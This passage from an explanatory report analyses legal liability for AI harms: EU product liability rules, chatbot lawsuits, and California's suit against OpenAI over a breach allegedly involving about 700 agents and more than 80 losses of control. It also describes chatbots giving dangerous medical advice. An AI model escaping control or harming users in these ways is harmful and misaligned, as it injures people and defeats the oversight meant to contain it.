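The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, removes some of these obstacles. It covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under a directive of 1985. (Some summaries give a start one day later, because the EU corrected the date in May 2026.)

The directive explicitly defines software as a product. Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a note on the directive's publication. A component can be software or a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. An open-weight model inside a chatbot counts as a software component, and a hosted model that the chatbot calls through an API probably counts as a related service.

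The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defects in the components it integrates. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective. The victim can then claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or EU representative.

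A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. The amount of computation used doesn't matter, so a company that stays far below the AI Act's one-third threshold could have no duties as a model provider and still have to compensate victims.

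Anyone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part they didn't affect. This defence suits a company that repainted a car with bad brakes, but it is harder to use after fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour on subjects the new data didn't cover.

### Applying the directive to the medicines chatbot

Suppose the overdose damages the customer's kidneys and costs her €800,000 in care and lost earnings. The six-person firm sells the chatbot under its own name, so it counts as the manufacturer. She has to prove that the chatbot was defective, but not which component caused the defect. That is a great advantage over a negligence claim, because the companies have to work out among themselves who in the value chain was responsible.

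If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps a screenshot and her medical records, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence such as logs and test results. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so if a cloud company holds the logs, suing the firm alone may not produce them.

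The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the firm fails to disclose the evidence, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Answering an ordinary question with a tenfold overdose looks like an obvious malfunction. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

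Subtler errors are harder to prove. If the chatbot wrongly advised a patient to wait a week before seeing a doctor, the malfunction might go unnoticed. The court must still presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the customer had entered the wrong weight. Her mistake could reduce her compensation, but a pharmacist's failure to notice the error would not reduce what the firm owes her.

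The firm might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the chatbot went on sale. This defence depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge, so failing to run a test is no excuse. Researchers found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's other behaviour, which would make the defence difficult here, although it might still cover a fault that depends on an unknown trigger. Member states can restrict this defence. The firm also can't blame a later software update if it consented to that update, as it may have done by building on a hosted model that the developer regularly replaces.

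If the firm has only €50,000, the customer will want to sue the model's developer too. She has to show that the model itself made the chatbot defective. She has a good case if the original model recommends the same dose, but if only the fine-tuned version does, the developer can attribute the defect to the design of the firm's product.

The developer may also have an open-source defence, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify, but a company that publishes one to attract customers to its paid services might not, since even a free supply can be commercial. If the exclusion applies and the firm is insolvent, the customer may get almost nothing. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims but doesn't require them to.

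### Losses outside the directive

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a patient | Yes, including resulting lost earnings |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes a company's customer records | No |
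| A law firm loses a case because of an invented ruling | No |
| A hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her sex | No, unless it also causes a listed kind of damage |
| An AI agent makes a bad payment from a customer's account | No |

Other laws and contracts may cover the excluded losses, but claimants lose the directive's help with evidence and proof. Financial losses matter more as people let agents shop and pay on their behalf. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the losses themselves.

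### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. A rejected job applicant could have used it to sue over discrimination, which the product directive doesn't cover.

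*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. The European Parliament argued about the directive again on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

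Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which aren't yet in force. Waiting to see how existing rules work before adding more is reasonable, and it would spare companies from preparing for another law while still adapting to the last one. But the AI Act doesn't compensate anyone, so even full enforcement wouldn't fill the gap her opponents describe.

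The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example of that gap. Hugging Face is a company, so it can't claim under the product directive, and OpenAI could argue that it never placed the experimental model on the market. The dispute over legislative gaps doesn't exactly follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see such gaps.

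### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major American case about a chatbot and a suicide also involved two links of the value chain. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the companion app Character.AI. The defendants were the app's maker (Character Technologies), its two founders and Google.

Character Technologies argued that product liability law didn't apply because the app was a service that conveyed ideas, and that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces this defence. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, rather than about the ideas in its conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026)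 compares this reasoning with cases against social media companies, in which plaintiffs challenged features such as endless scrolling rather than other users' posts.

The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the developer's design choices help produce its words. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a tendency to agree with a distressed user is both a result of training and part of what the chatbot writes.

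Google argued that the complaint identified no Google parts in the app. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and had given its maker access to essential technical infrastructure. The judge found that these allegations could make Google liable as a component-part manufacturer, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that the families' lawyers also claimed the start-up's founders had developed the underlying technology while at Google. Google rehired both founders in August 2024 and licensed some of the start-up's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

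At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Judge Conway therefore didn't find that the app was defective, that it caused the death or that Google was responsible. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that all the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The terms of the settlements are secret.

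eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* treats the cases as having established that chatbot apps can be products. That is too strong, because one trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. It is also uncertain how far the component theory would extend. A developer that publishes weights and never hears from the integrator has done much less than Google allegedly did.

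### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

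The court hasn't decided whether they are right. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, grouped Raine with 11 other suits and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. The Raines had opposed this. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI was liable. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself. That ruling concerned the overlap with the state cases, not OpenAI's liability.

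In a more recent suit, which resembles the medicines example, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI is both the model's developer and the integrator in all these cases, so we will learn little from them about how to divide liability between separate companies.

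California's own case is more about public protection than compensation. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a community shares. OpenAI has acknowledged the breach itself. The state also alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

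Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

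California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits those practices produced, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000. If it counted every user OpenAI allegedly misled, the penalties could reach billions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

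In September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents and other misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The proposal isn't law, but including users would extend liability to both ends of the value chain.

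### How contracts and insurance move the cost

If a court orders one company to pay, a contract may shift that cost to another. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Disclaimers and liability caps instead limit what a supplier owes its customer.

Suppose the pharmacy customer recovers her €800,000 from the small firm, although the fault was in the developer's model. If the developer's terms validly cap its liability at the €20,000 the firm paid in the past year, the firm bears the other €780,000. The terms might also require the firm to indemnify the developer, so that the firm also pays for successful claims against the developer. Large developers can usually dictate such terms to small customers.

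These contracts can't reduce what a company owes the injured person under the EU directive. The directive also protects small software suppliers from claims by a company that integrates their software, if that company agreed to waive its right to claim. This protection doesn't help a small firm that builds on a large developer's model.

Some indemnities shift the cost of harm from the business using a model to its supplier. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to cover certain copyright claims against its business customers over its AI's output. A developer would take a much greater risk by covering claims over medical advice, because it doesn't control which patients rely on the answers.

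Insurance spreads the cost further. A general liability policy may cover bodily injury from a faulty product without mentioning AI, but since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI. Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording, wrote these clauses. Specialist insurers have instead started to offer AI cover, including some at Lloyd's of London that began covering losses from chatbot errors in 2025. Insurance often cannot cover fines or intentional wrongdoing.

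Shared models are a particular problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 chatbot firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely have more than 20. If all the firms use one model and its faults affect them all at once, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion of claims in the other. The average is €10 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive the second.

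Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability for deployers of AI agents could discourage companies from using them if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This warning supports their own proposal, a technical system that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. But insurers do need to know whose agent caused a loss before they can price the risk.

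### Does liability make developers more careful?

Calabresi's reasoning about the cheapest way to avoid accidents suggests that liability will make developers more careful, but only if they expect to pay. Suppose a fault will cause €10 million of harm and the developer can repair it for €1 million. Repairing it saves the developer money only if the developer would otherwise expect to pay for more than a tenth of the harm. If victims can't identify the developer, or its contracts pass the cost to integrators, it may not repair the fault.

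There is some evidence that lawsuits change companies' behaviour. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, a year after Garcia's suit. Both companies were also under pressure from the press and politicians, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

Liability can also make companies careful in unhelpful ways. A developer might forbid all medical uses, including good ones, or avoid recording known faults because the records could become evidence. The EU directive's presumptions and its objective test of scientific knowledge reduce the benefit of staying ignorant, but they don't remove it in fault-based claims.

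For very large harms, having to pay compensation is too weak a deterrent because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth €100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a €1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is €10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most €1 billion. A safeguard that costs €3 billion a year and prevents the disaster would benefit society greatly but lose money for shareholders. Insurance can't cover the difference, and after a sufficiently bad disaster there may be no working court to award compensation.

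Legal claims over diffuse harms fail for a different reason. If a faulty agent costs ten million people €5 each, the total loss is €50 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover €5. Group lawsuits and suits by attorneys general can combine such losses. They are much less useful when thousands of employers use models instead of hiring beginners, because the models work as intended and nobody has a legal right to those jobs.

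Public nuisance claims could help with some large risks, because a court can order a company to change its conduct before a disaster happens. If California wins, OpenAI might have to contain its agents better even though the Hugging Face breach caused limited damage. But the judge would have to decide what adequate containment requires, a technical question of the kind legislators usually leave to a regulator.
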